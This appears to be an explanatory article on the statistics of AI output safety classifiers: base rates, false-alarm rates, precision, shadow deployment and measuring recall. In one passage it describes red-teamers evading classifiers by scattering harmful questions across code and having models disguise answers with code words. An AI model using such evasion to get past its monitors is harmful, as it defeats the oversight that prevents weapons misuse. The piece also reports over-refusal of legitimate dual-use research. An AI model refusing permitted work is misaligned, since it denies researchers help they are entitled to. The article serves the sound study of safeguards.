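# False alarms from AI output safety classifiers: base rates, thresholds and costs at scale

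## What an output safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

An output safety classifier is an automated system that reads what an AI model has written, with or without the user's request, and scores it for a defined kind of harm. AI companies run these classifiers on their chatbots and coding tools to stop the rare answer that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes them as "smaller, automated AI systems" that work alongside the main model.

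A classifier can miss a harmful answer or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones, so false alarms deserve more attention than their small percentages suggest. When one occurs, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system passed the question "What is protein?" to a less capable model.

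### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how laboratories grow a virus for a live vaccine. The first safeguard is the model's own training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained its GPT-5 reasoning models to refuse all help with weaponization and to give no detailed, actionable help on biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The user would probably get a general overview but no protocol. This training sometimes fails. The main reasoning model stayed within policy 92.1% of the time on difficult prompts from red teamers (testers who try to make a system misbehave) with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and 95.7% of the time on a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. OpenAI built its other safeguards to handle the remaining cases.

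The next safeguard is a monitor outside the model. OpenAI runs a two-tier monitor that scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer. A fast classifier first decides whether the text concerns biology. The vaccine question does, so the system escalates it to a second model, which reasons about where the response falls in a list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. Checking the request is a different job from checking the answer, even when the same software does both. A vaccine developer and an attacker could type the same question, and before the model replies, the monitor has only that question to assess. After the reply, it can check whether the answer is a textbook overview or a set of working instructions.

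Offline monitoring is the last stage and happens after the user has received the answer. OpenAI combines automated scans with review by biothreat experts to find and ban accounts. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Anthropic. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and the same model that held the conversation records whether it involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether the model refused. Users do not see this assessment. It also does not block anything, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* points out, because the real-time safeguards handle blocking. A wrong flag at this stage takes some of a reviewer's time but does not deprive the user of an answer, so offline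 monitoring can tolerate more wrong flags than real-time blocking can.

The output classifier scores answers after the model's safety training has already shaped them. A refusal counts as a harmless answer, however dangerous the request was. When training leads the model to refuse a dangerous request, the classifier receives a harmless answer instead of a harmful one, so harmless answers make up an even larger share of what it scores.

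### Request, answer or both

An input classifier reads only the request, and an output-only classifier reads only the answer. Anthropic used to pair the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past the pair. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so that the request looked like ordinary code. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The disguised answer looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the instruction to use the code word.

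Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the request. An exchange is one user request together with the model's answer, and it is the default unit of counting from here on. In tests with human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The new rate is less than half the old one, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only two could be chance. Other results also favor the exchange classifier. Attackers took 100 hours to find the one technique that beat it on every test question, whereas they found four such techniques against the old pair, at an average of 27 hours each. Refusals on live traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%, so reading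 the request and answer together seems to have helped ordinary users too. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair.

The exchange classifier in those tests was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and it guarded Claude Opus 4, a much larger one. Companies that pair models this way rely on the idea that checking an answer may be easier than producing it. A model writing a working synthesis route has to get the chemistry right at every step, whereas a checker only has to recognise that the text is a synthesis route and return a single score. The difference in difficulty or cost between the two jobs is called the generator–verifier gap. Without this gap, a company would need a guard as capable as the model it guards, and the check could cost as much as the answer. Disguised answers are harder to check, because the checker must first work out what the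 text means. Even if each check is cheap, the total may not be, because the classifier has to run on every exchange and people have to review some of the flags.

### Which harms, and why the line is hard to draw

These classifiers have narrow targets. Anthropic built the ones above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules on what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Cyberattacks are the other main target. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block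 penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), the writing of exploits and most biology research. Fraud is outside the scope of Anthropic's cyber classifiers, although a separate classifier may cover it.

Dual-use requests are harder to classify than requests about homework or nerve agents, because the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came out of work that isolated toxic components of snake venom. The overlap is wider still in computer security, where professional testers use the same techniques as criminals, but with the owner's permission.

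Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems are "prohibited use", which the classifiers should always block. Exploit development and moving from machine to machine inside a network are "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 also blocks until the company can better identify trustworthy users. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign use" includes debugging and installing patches. Whether a high-risk request is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and under what authority, and a classifier can rarely verify either from the text.

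A biological case from May 2026 shows how such context can affect the way a request is judged. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to change how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic accepted that similar research could lead to better vaccines. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, the company became more suspicious partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute, although the researchers appeared to be civilians. The same research might have seemed less suspicious at a university hospital.

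In error counts, "harmful" means harmful under the classifier's policy, whatever the user intends. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology explicitly includes work that could benefit vaccines and therapies. If a vaccine researcher's request falls in that category and is blocked, it counts as a correct flag, even though the researcher would probably call it a mistake. Declining or downgrading requests that the system should have answered is usually called over-refusal, and a strict policy can produce a lot of it while few false positives are counted.

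Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 too. Two companies' error rates are comparable only if their policies define violations in the same way.

### Counting the errors

A classifier produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated likelihood of harm. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every exchange that scores above it. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. For several of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

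The table below gives invented results for 10,000 exchanges at one fixed threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 32 | 9,958 | 9,990 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

Ten exchanges in 10,000 are harmful under the policy, so the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is 0.1%. The classifier flags 8 of those 10, so its recall, the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, is 80%. The two it misses are false negatives. It also flags 32 of the 9,990 harmless exchanges, which gives a false positive rate of 0.32%. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Its flag rate, the share of all exchanges that it flags, is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%.

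Plain accuracy is of little use here. This classifier labels 9,966 exchanges correctly, or 99.66%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would label 9,990 correctly.

The false positive rate and precision both depend on the same 32 mistakes, but the false positive rate compares them with all harmless exchanges, while precision reflects their share of flagged exchanges. The false positive rate is more relevant to a user with an ordinary question, since it shows that about one harmless exchange in 312 is wrongly flagged. Precision is more relevant to a reviewer, who will find nothing wrong in four out of five flagged exchanges. Reporting only the false positive rate can make the system look nearly perfect, while reporting only precision can make it look broken.

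Precision also depends on the mix of exchanges in the test. OpenAI published a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% for its second-tier monitor, so about one flag in three was wrong. But it deliberately made the test hard by including borderline biology questions and attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor. On live traffic, the typical harmless exchange would be easier to clear, which would raise precision, but there would be far more harmless exchanges for each harmful one, which would lower it. The published figures are not enough to determine which effect would be larger.

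Recall needs similar care, because someone has to decide which exchanges were truly harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that the self-assessment method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss. The 1% would mean around 100 wrong flags in 10,000 harmless conversations, three times as many as in the table. That may be acceptable for a system that only queues conversations for review, but it would annoy many people if the system blocked answers.

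Published figures most often blur the flag rate and the false positive rate. The two are connected:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

In the table, correct flags contribute 0.08 percentage points and false alarms 0.32, for a total flag rate of 0.4%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system for a month as a shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic and the company recorded its decisions without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which they correctly call a flag rate. Anthropic's public summary gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is a false positive rate. The two rates would be nearly equal only if almost every flag was a mistake.

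Mistaking the flag rate for the false positive rate does users no harm. If anything, it overstates the system's errors, because harmful traffic is so rare that the false positive rate can hardly be higher than the flag rate. The mistake matters much more when estimating precision, the share of flags that are correct, because five flags in 10,000 could come from five attackers or five students.

A change in the number of flags likewise doesn't show how precision or recall has changed. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security. A 55% cut would reduce the 40 flags in the table to 18. If the classifier still caught all 8 harmful exchanges, false alarms would drop from 32 to 10 and precision would more than double, to 44%. But the 18 flags could also consist of 4 harmful exchanges and 14 harmless ones, in which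 case recall would have halved. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which is a claim about recall that the number of blocks cannot confirm.

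## Predicting how many alarms will be false

In the invented table of 10,000 exchanges, four out of five flags were wrong. Predicting that proportion before launch, when there are no flags to inspect, requires the base rate, the recall and the false positive rate.

### The precision formula

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, and suppose that N exchanges pass through the classifier. Nπ of them are harmful, and the classifier flags Nπr of those. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those by mistake. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and N cancels because it appears in every term:

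precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the table's figures (π = 0.001, r = 0.8, f = 0.0032), the formula gives 0.0008 / 0.004, or 20%, which matches the count.

Bayes' rule leads to the same place. It converts the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flagged)

The vertical bar means "given that". On the right-hand side, the first term is recall, the second is the base rate, and the denominator is the flag rate, πr + (1 − π)f. Precision is therefore πr divided by the flag rate. This form is useful because an operator can calculate the flag rate from a day's logs without knowing which flags were correct.

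Odds make the structure easier to see:

odds that a flagged exchange is harmful = π / (1 − π) × r / f

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by r/f. In the table this ratio is 250, so odds of 1 to 999 before the check become 250 to 999 after it, or about 1 to 4. When harm is rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the odds after a flag are approximately πr/f. If these odds equal 1, half the flags are right, and if they equal 1/100, about one flag in 100 is right. A false positive rate of 0.05% is therefore small relative to a base rate of 10% but very large relative to a base rate of one in a million.

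People tend to overlook π when they judge a test by its accuracy, a mistake that psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that never misses a case but wrongly gives 1% of healthy people a positive result. Among 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about ten who are not, so only about 9% of positive results are correct. Doctors usually avoid the problem by testing people who already have symptoms, among whom the disease is more common. Scoring every answer a company's chatbot writes is like screening the whole population.

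### A billion exchanges a day

The largest chatbots handle so many messages that even a very small false alarm rate produces a large number of false alarms. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. ChatGPT then had just over 700 million weekly users. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, OpenAI's Adam Fry told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*. If each user still sent as many messages as in 2025, the daily total would exceed 4 billion. A round figure of 1 billion exchanges a day is therefore low for the market leader and easy to scale up.

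Suppose 1 in 1 million of those exchanges is harmful. This figure is illustrative, since base rates this low are hard to measure. Suppose also that recall is 95%. Anthropic reported that its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though recall on live traffic may differ from recall on test attacks. For the false positive rate, we can use 0.05%, the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured in shadow deployment. Because that rate includes any correct flags, it is roughly a ceiling on their system's false positive rate.

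Out of 1 billion exchanges, 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier flags 950 of them. It also flags 0.05% of the 999,999,000 harmless exchanges, or about 500,000. Precision is 950 out of roughly 501,000, or 0.19%, so about one flag in 527 is correct. The table below repeats the calculation for other assumed base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful exchanges a day | True flags | False flags | Precision |
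|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 950 | about 500,000 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | about 500,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 95,000 | about 500,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | about 500,000 | 66% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because it depends almost entirely on traffic and the false positive rate. An operator can therefore predict the number of false alarms fairly well even if they know very little about precision. When harm is rare, a tenfold error in the base rate produces nearly a tenfold error in precision.

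The last row probably assumes too many harmful exchanges, at least for the traffic that Cunningham and colleagues studied. With 95% recall and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, correct flags alone would make up 0.095% of traffic, nearly twice the share their system flagged in total. If its recall on live traffic was close to 95%, at most about 1 in 1,900 exchanges were harmful.

Half the flags will be right when the false positive rate f equals πr / (1 − π), where π is the base rate and r is the recall. With a recall of 95% and a base rate of 1 in 1 million, f must be about 1 in 1 million, some 500 times lower than 0.05%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, f must be about 1 in 10,500, a roughly fivefold improvement that may take only ordinary engineering work.

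Raising recall barely improves precision. Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, instead of 95% of them, would raise precision only from 0.19% to 0.20%, because there would still be 500,000 false flags. The extra 50 catches a day may still matter a great deal for safety. Halving the false positive rate while keeping recall at 95% would double precision to 0.38%. Recall can rise by only about a twentieth from 95%, whereas the false positive rate can in principle keep falling by factors of ten.

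OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to develop a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early testing it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones. The reduction therefore came entirely from false alarms, and precision rose by a factor of 1.9 (1/0.52), which is consistent with the article's description of flagged images as twice as likely to be abusive.

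#### Precision on a test set

Published precision figures often come from tests in which harm is common. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested three safety classifiers on 600 harmless and 5,761 harmful items, a base rate of about 91%. One classifier, built on a small Qwen language model, caught 70.8% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99.4%. The paper says that almost nothing the classifiers block is harmless, which is true of that collection of prompts. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop to 1.8% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1 million, about one flag in 54,000 would be right.

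The remedy is to calculate precision at the base rates the operator expects, and to state those rates. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian–Russian speech, calculates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Its figures are deliberately cautious because they use the low end of its estimate for recall and the high end for false positives. Those base rates might suit a forum with a harassment problem, but they are 10,000 to 100,000 times the one-in-a-million rate assumed above for catastrophic misuse.

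*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) runs the calculation for defences against AI-driven deception. In 100,000 hypothetical interactions with a base rate of 0.1%, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and allows 99.9% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4%. The paper notes that the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of how well a detector separates two classes, does not change with the base rate, so it does not reflect a collapse in precision. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks are more concentrated. This raises π for the exchanges the classifier checks, but the classifier misses any harm elsewhere.

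### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers worked through this arithmetic for intrusion detection systems, which scan activity on a computer network for signs of a break-in. Break-ins are rare compared with ordinary use. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer, who probably had other duties too. He assumed that each day the site would log 1,000,000 audit records and suffer two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Twenty records in a million is a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

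Axelsson then calculated how often an alarm would be real. Even if the system caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. Grouping the records into 100,000 events of ten records each gives the same result, with two true alarms a day and one false one. At the same false alarm rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, about 58% of alarms would be correct. If the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the officer would receive 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% would be correct. One person might still be able to check 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that people would have stopped caring about them by then.

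In an expanded version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared this requirement with published tests. The systems that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, but he left open whether they would do as well in the field. In one large evaluation, the attacks had changed between training and testing, but he suspected that the harmless background traffic had not. If so, the evaluation would have understated how often false alarms occur in practice.

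Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system is its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise intrusions. Engineers should therefore judge a false alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect, not the number of possible false alarms. The πr/f ratio expresses this comparison. In the billion-exchange example, where the assumed base rate is 20 times lower than Axelsson's, the same two-thirds precision would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 2 million.

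The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion about usefulness also depends on how people respond to false alarms, and Axelsson had less evidence for that. He found no experiments on security officers, so he relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. For chatbots, growth lowers precision only if harmless use grows faster than harmful use. If both double, the number of false flags also doubles, but precision stays the same.

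### Exchanges, conversations and sessions

Axelsson's million records and his 100,000 events describe the same day, so the number of false alarms depends on which unit the system judges. A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means about ten false alarms a day if it judges single records and about one if it judges events. Axelsson listed the choice of unit as an unsolved problem. For a chatbot, the unit might be an exchange, a conversation, a working session or an account, and a rate that seems negligible for one can produce a noticeable number of false alarms for another.

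Let q be the chance that one harmless exchange triggers a false flag. The chance that it passes is 1 − q. If the classifier's errors on different exchanges are independent, the chance that n exchanges in a row all pass is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.05% and n = 100, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9995^100, or 4.9%. About one harmless session in 20 would therefore contain a false flag, although only one harmless exchange in 2,000 is falsely flagged. The chance is 0.5% for ten exchanges and 39% for 1,000. When nq is small, the chance is close to nq.

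A refusal rate per conversation cannot be compared directly with a rate per query, because a conversation can contain many queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic describes the fall from that figure to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the newer figure is a share of queries. If a refusal anywhere in a conversation counted towards the older figure, and if errors were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would produce 0.38% per conversation once conversations averaged seven or eight queries. The improvement may still be large, but the two percentages are not enough to determine its size. Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates on live traffic of 0.073% for their version of the old system and 0.050% for the new one,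 a drop of about a third.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely safe to assume for a classifier. If it wrongly flags one question about growing a virus, it will probably flag the follow-up too, because the subject and much of the wording carry over. Some users also get more false flags than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their activation probe, a small classifier that uses internal numbers the main model has already computed, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A chemist would therefore get more false flags from the probe than a novelist would.

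Suppose that 1% of sessions concern biology, that each exchange in them has a 5% chance of a false flag, and that no other session gets one. The average rate is then 0.05% per exchange. Over 100 exchanges, 99.4% of the biology sessions contain at least one false flag, so the tool barely works for biologists, even though only about 1% of all sessions are affected, compared with 4.9% under independence. However the flags cluster, the overall share of affected sessions cannot exceed nq, the number of exchanges per session times the average rate, which is 5% here. The independent figure is therefore close to the worst case for users as a whole, but it can greatly underestimate the share of affected sessions in one profession.

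Dependence matters just as much to an operator who hopes to raise precision by waiting for repeated flags. Suppose the billion daily exchanges form 10 million sessions of 100, and the 1,000 harmful exchanges come from 100 attackers who make ten each. With independent errors, nearly 490,000 harmless sessions would contain at least one false flag, but only about 200 would contain three or more. Almost every attacker would reach three, so a rule that acted only on the third flag would have a precision of about one third, up from 0.19%. If the errors instead clustered in biology as before, about 88,000 harmless biology sessions would reach three flags, and the rule's precision would fall to roughly 0.1%. The average false positive rate is the same in both cases, so an operator who knew only that average could not tell whether the rule would work.

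### What a mostly wrong flag is good for

A classifier with a precision of 0.19% may still be useful, depending on what happens after a false alarm. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, police used facial recognition software to scan about 170,000 football fans for people of interest. Scientific American reports that 2,297 of the 2,470 people it flagged were false matches, a precision of 7%, and that the episode led to a long legal battle. The same article notes that most fire alarms are also false, yet few people want to remove them. A false fire alarm sends people outside for a few minutes, whereas a false match may lead to a police stop.

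Precision is also a poor measure of how informative a flag is. In the billion-exchange example, a flag raises the probability of harm from one in a million to about one in 527. Nearly all the flagged exchanges are still harmless, but the flagged group includes 95% of the harmful exchanges and makes up only 0.05% of the traffic, so checking it carefully takes far less work than checking everything carefully.

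A low-precision flag is poor evidence against a person. If a company treated each flag in the example as proof of bad intent, it would be wrong more than 99.8% of the time. The actual error rate would be even higher, because even a correct flag shows only a breach of policy, not bad intent.

Police referrals show how much screening is needed between a flag and an accusation. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, and reserves in-depth investigation for a limited subset of cases. The company made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Even at mid-2025 traffic, users would have sent about 230 billion messages in that time, or roughly a billion for every referral. If an automatic system had reported every flag to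 the police, a false positive rate of 1 in 1 million, far lower than any discussed above, would have produced about 230,000 false reports over the quarter.

A high bar for referring users to the police can miss a future attacker. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI detected the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that human reviewers banned the account but did not identify credible and imminent planning, so the company did not refer the case to the police. The flag was correct and was enough for a ban, but reviewers could not tell from it, or from what else they could see at the time, that this user was among the very few who would go on to kill.

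When alarms take little time to check, a system can be worth running even if all of them are false. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a trial of a detector for malicious software packages at a company with only about 43 packages a day to check. The researchers set it to tolerate many false alarms so that it would catch more attacks. Over 37 days it raised 46 alarms, and because no attack occurred, precision was zero, but checking the alarms took an engineer only a few minutes a day. For the maintainers of PyPI, a public library of Python code with far more traffic, the researchers chose a much stricter setting, which produced about 2.5 true and 2.2 false alarms a day.

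*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly describes a choice between responding to every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which let the operator delay acting on a signal. Waiting suits investigations better than chatbots, where a harmful answer may reach the user within seconds. Blocking has to happen immediately, so it must be mild enough to be tolerable when it is wrong.

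An automatic block can meet that condition. It needs no reviewer and involves no accusation, and the user can rephrase the question or accept an answer from a weaker model. In the billion-exchange example, the classifier would block or downgrade about 526 harmless exchanges for every harmful one it stopped. Those 526 minor inconveniences seem acceptable if the harmful answer would have given real help to someone building a biological weapon, but not if it would have repeated what is in any textbook. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* holds that acceptable precision depends on the cost of an intervention and the harm it prevents, and the choice of threshold should take those costs into account.

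The case for blocking is weakest where false flags cluster on particular users. A novelist who loses one answer in 2,000 may never notice, but a virologist who is blocked in nearly every session can't get around this by occasionally rephrasing a question, so for that user the block is disruptive and hard to reverse.

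## Measuring error rates and base rates that are very small

The billion-exchange example assumed a base rate of 1 in 1 million, a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. In practice an operator has to measure these figures. Harmless exchanges are plentiful, so measuring the false positive rate mainly requires a large enough sample. Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the harmful exchanges that the classifier missed.

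### The policy, the unit and the harmless sample

The operator first defines what counts as harmful and which unit to count, because changing either changes every rate. Sharma and colleagues used the same method to train classifiers under two policies. Classifiers that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points. Under a broader policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

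Developers can estimate the false alarm rate by running the classifier on a random sample of live exchanges. If harm is very rare, they can count every flag as a false alarm without labeling the sample first. At a base rate of 1 in 1 million, 770,000 random exchanges contain fewer than one harmful exchange on average, so this shortcut barely changes the estimate.

If a classifier raises no false flags in n harmless exchanges, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is f, the chance that all n exchanges pass is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. For example, if a classifier raises no false flags in 6,000 harmless exchanges, its rate is below about 0.05% at the same confidence level.

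A classifier's true false alarm rate has to be far below 0.05% for it to pass that test reliably. At exactly 0.05%, it would raise three false flags on average and pass only one time in 20. At 0.01%, it would still fail almost half the time.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes an automated screen for AI-written genome designs. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its false-refusal rate. Getting the bound down to 1% would have required 299 plans without a refusal. According to the paper, the bound applies only to this collection, because the plans vary a few ingredients within fixed templates and are not independent draws from real use. Outside the collection, the developers found and corrected two cases in which particular wording led to a false refusal.

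Estimating a rate takes far more data than bounding it. To get within a fraction d of the true rate with 95% confidence, an operator needs roughly this many harmless exchanges:

n ≈ 1.96² / (d² × f)

| Goal, for a rate of about 0.05% | Harmless exchanges | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 0.05% | 6,000 | none allowed |
| Estimate it to within a half | 31,000 | about 15 |
| Estimate it to within a fifth | 192,000 | about 96 |
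| Estimate it to within a tenth | 770,000 | about 384 |

The accuracy of an estimated false-flag rate depends on the number of false flags in the sample. Whatever the rate, the operator needs about 384 false flags to estimate it to within a tenth of its value. This figure assumes that exchanges are independent, so a sample should include only one or a few from each user, since a hundred flags from one chemist's long session reveal little about the rate for other users.

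### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment tests the classifier on the real mix of users without refusing anyone. Because the logs include a score for each exchange, the operator can later work out what any other threshold would have flagged.

At a billion exchanges a day, 770,000 would arrive in little more than a minute. But a minute of traffic would come mostly from countries where people were awake, so a trial should run long enough to cover different hours, weekdays and seasons. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, which includes the year-end holidays, when laboratories and classrooms may be quieter than usual.

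Shadow deployment cannot show how people respond to being blocked. Some users will rephrase and try again, which adds flags, while attackers will learn from each refusal. The results also may not carry over to a new model if its abilities attract different users.

### Labelling a sample of flags

Reviewers label a random sample of flags to estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct. If precision is near the middle of its range, about 400 labels are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. If it is very low, the rule for zero counts applies again, so finding no harmful exchange among 300 flags shows that precision is below about 1%.

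Reviewers also make mistakes, and these limit what they can measure. Let p be the true precision, s the share of truly harmful flags that reviewers recognise, and g the share of harmless flags that they wrongly label harmful. Then:

measured precision = s × p + g × (1 − p)

In the billion-exchange example, precision was 0.19%, so 1,000 flags would include about two harmful exchanges. If reviewers recognize both but mislabel 1% of the harmless ones, they will report about 12 harmful exchanges, and measured precision will be about six times the true value. If g is the share of harmless exchanges that reviewers label harmful, and s is the share of harmful exchanges that they label harmful, measured precision must lie between g and s however good or bad the classifier is, as long as s is larger than g.

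A 1% error rate is probably optimistic for hard cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. When labels were compared with expert judgments in one policy area, a majority vote of three language-model calls had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than that of a single trained reviewer. Since no rate can be negative, the reviewer must have mislabelled at least 2.7% of the harmless items.

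A second review of every flag that the first reviewer calls harmful helps a lot and adds little work, since only 12 of the 1,000 flags above would need one. If the two reviewers erred independently, g would drop from 1% to 0.01%. In practice they will probably make mistakes on the same borderline cases, so the improvement will be smaller.

### Looking for misses

Recall also depends on the harmful exchanges the classifier did not flag. In the example, it misses 50 harmful exchanges out of a billion, so a reviewer reading unflagged exchanges at random would find, on average, one miss in every 20 million.

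A more efficient method is to oversample items with high scores and then correct for the oversampling. Pinterest draws each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. The estimate then weights each labelled item by the inverse of its selection probability. According to Dobi and colleagues, this raised the share of rule-breaking items in the labelled sample by a factor of 6 to 11 without biasing the estimate. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise, because a few items with large weights then dominate it. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself.

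A chatbot's operator could split unflagged exchanges into a high-scoring band and a low-scoring band. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses fall in the high band, and reviewers label 100,000 exchanges from each band.

| Unflagged exchanges | Number | Misses found | Exchanges each label represents | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 1 million | 4 | 10 | 40 | about 90 |
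| Low scores | 999 million | 0 | 9,990 | 0 | about 30,000 |

The estimated recall is 950 out of 990, or 96%, which is close to the true 95%. But the data are also consistent with 30,000 misses in the low band, which would put recall at only about 3%. Labelling errors can distort the estimate further. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of the low-scoring exchanges as harmful, they would report about 100 misses there, and reweighting would turn these into a million.

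This uncertainty is greatest for the attacks that matter most, because disguised attacks that evade the classifier also get low scores. Drawing the sample with a second, different detector can uncover some of them, but not those that evade both detectors, so recall on live traffic remains the least certain of the three figures.

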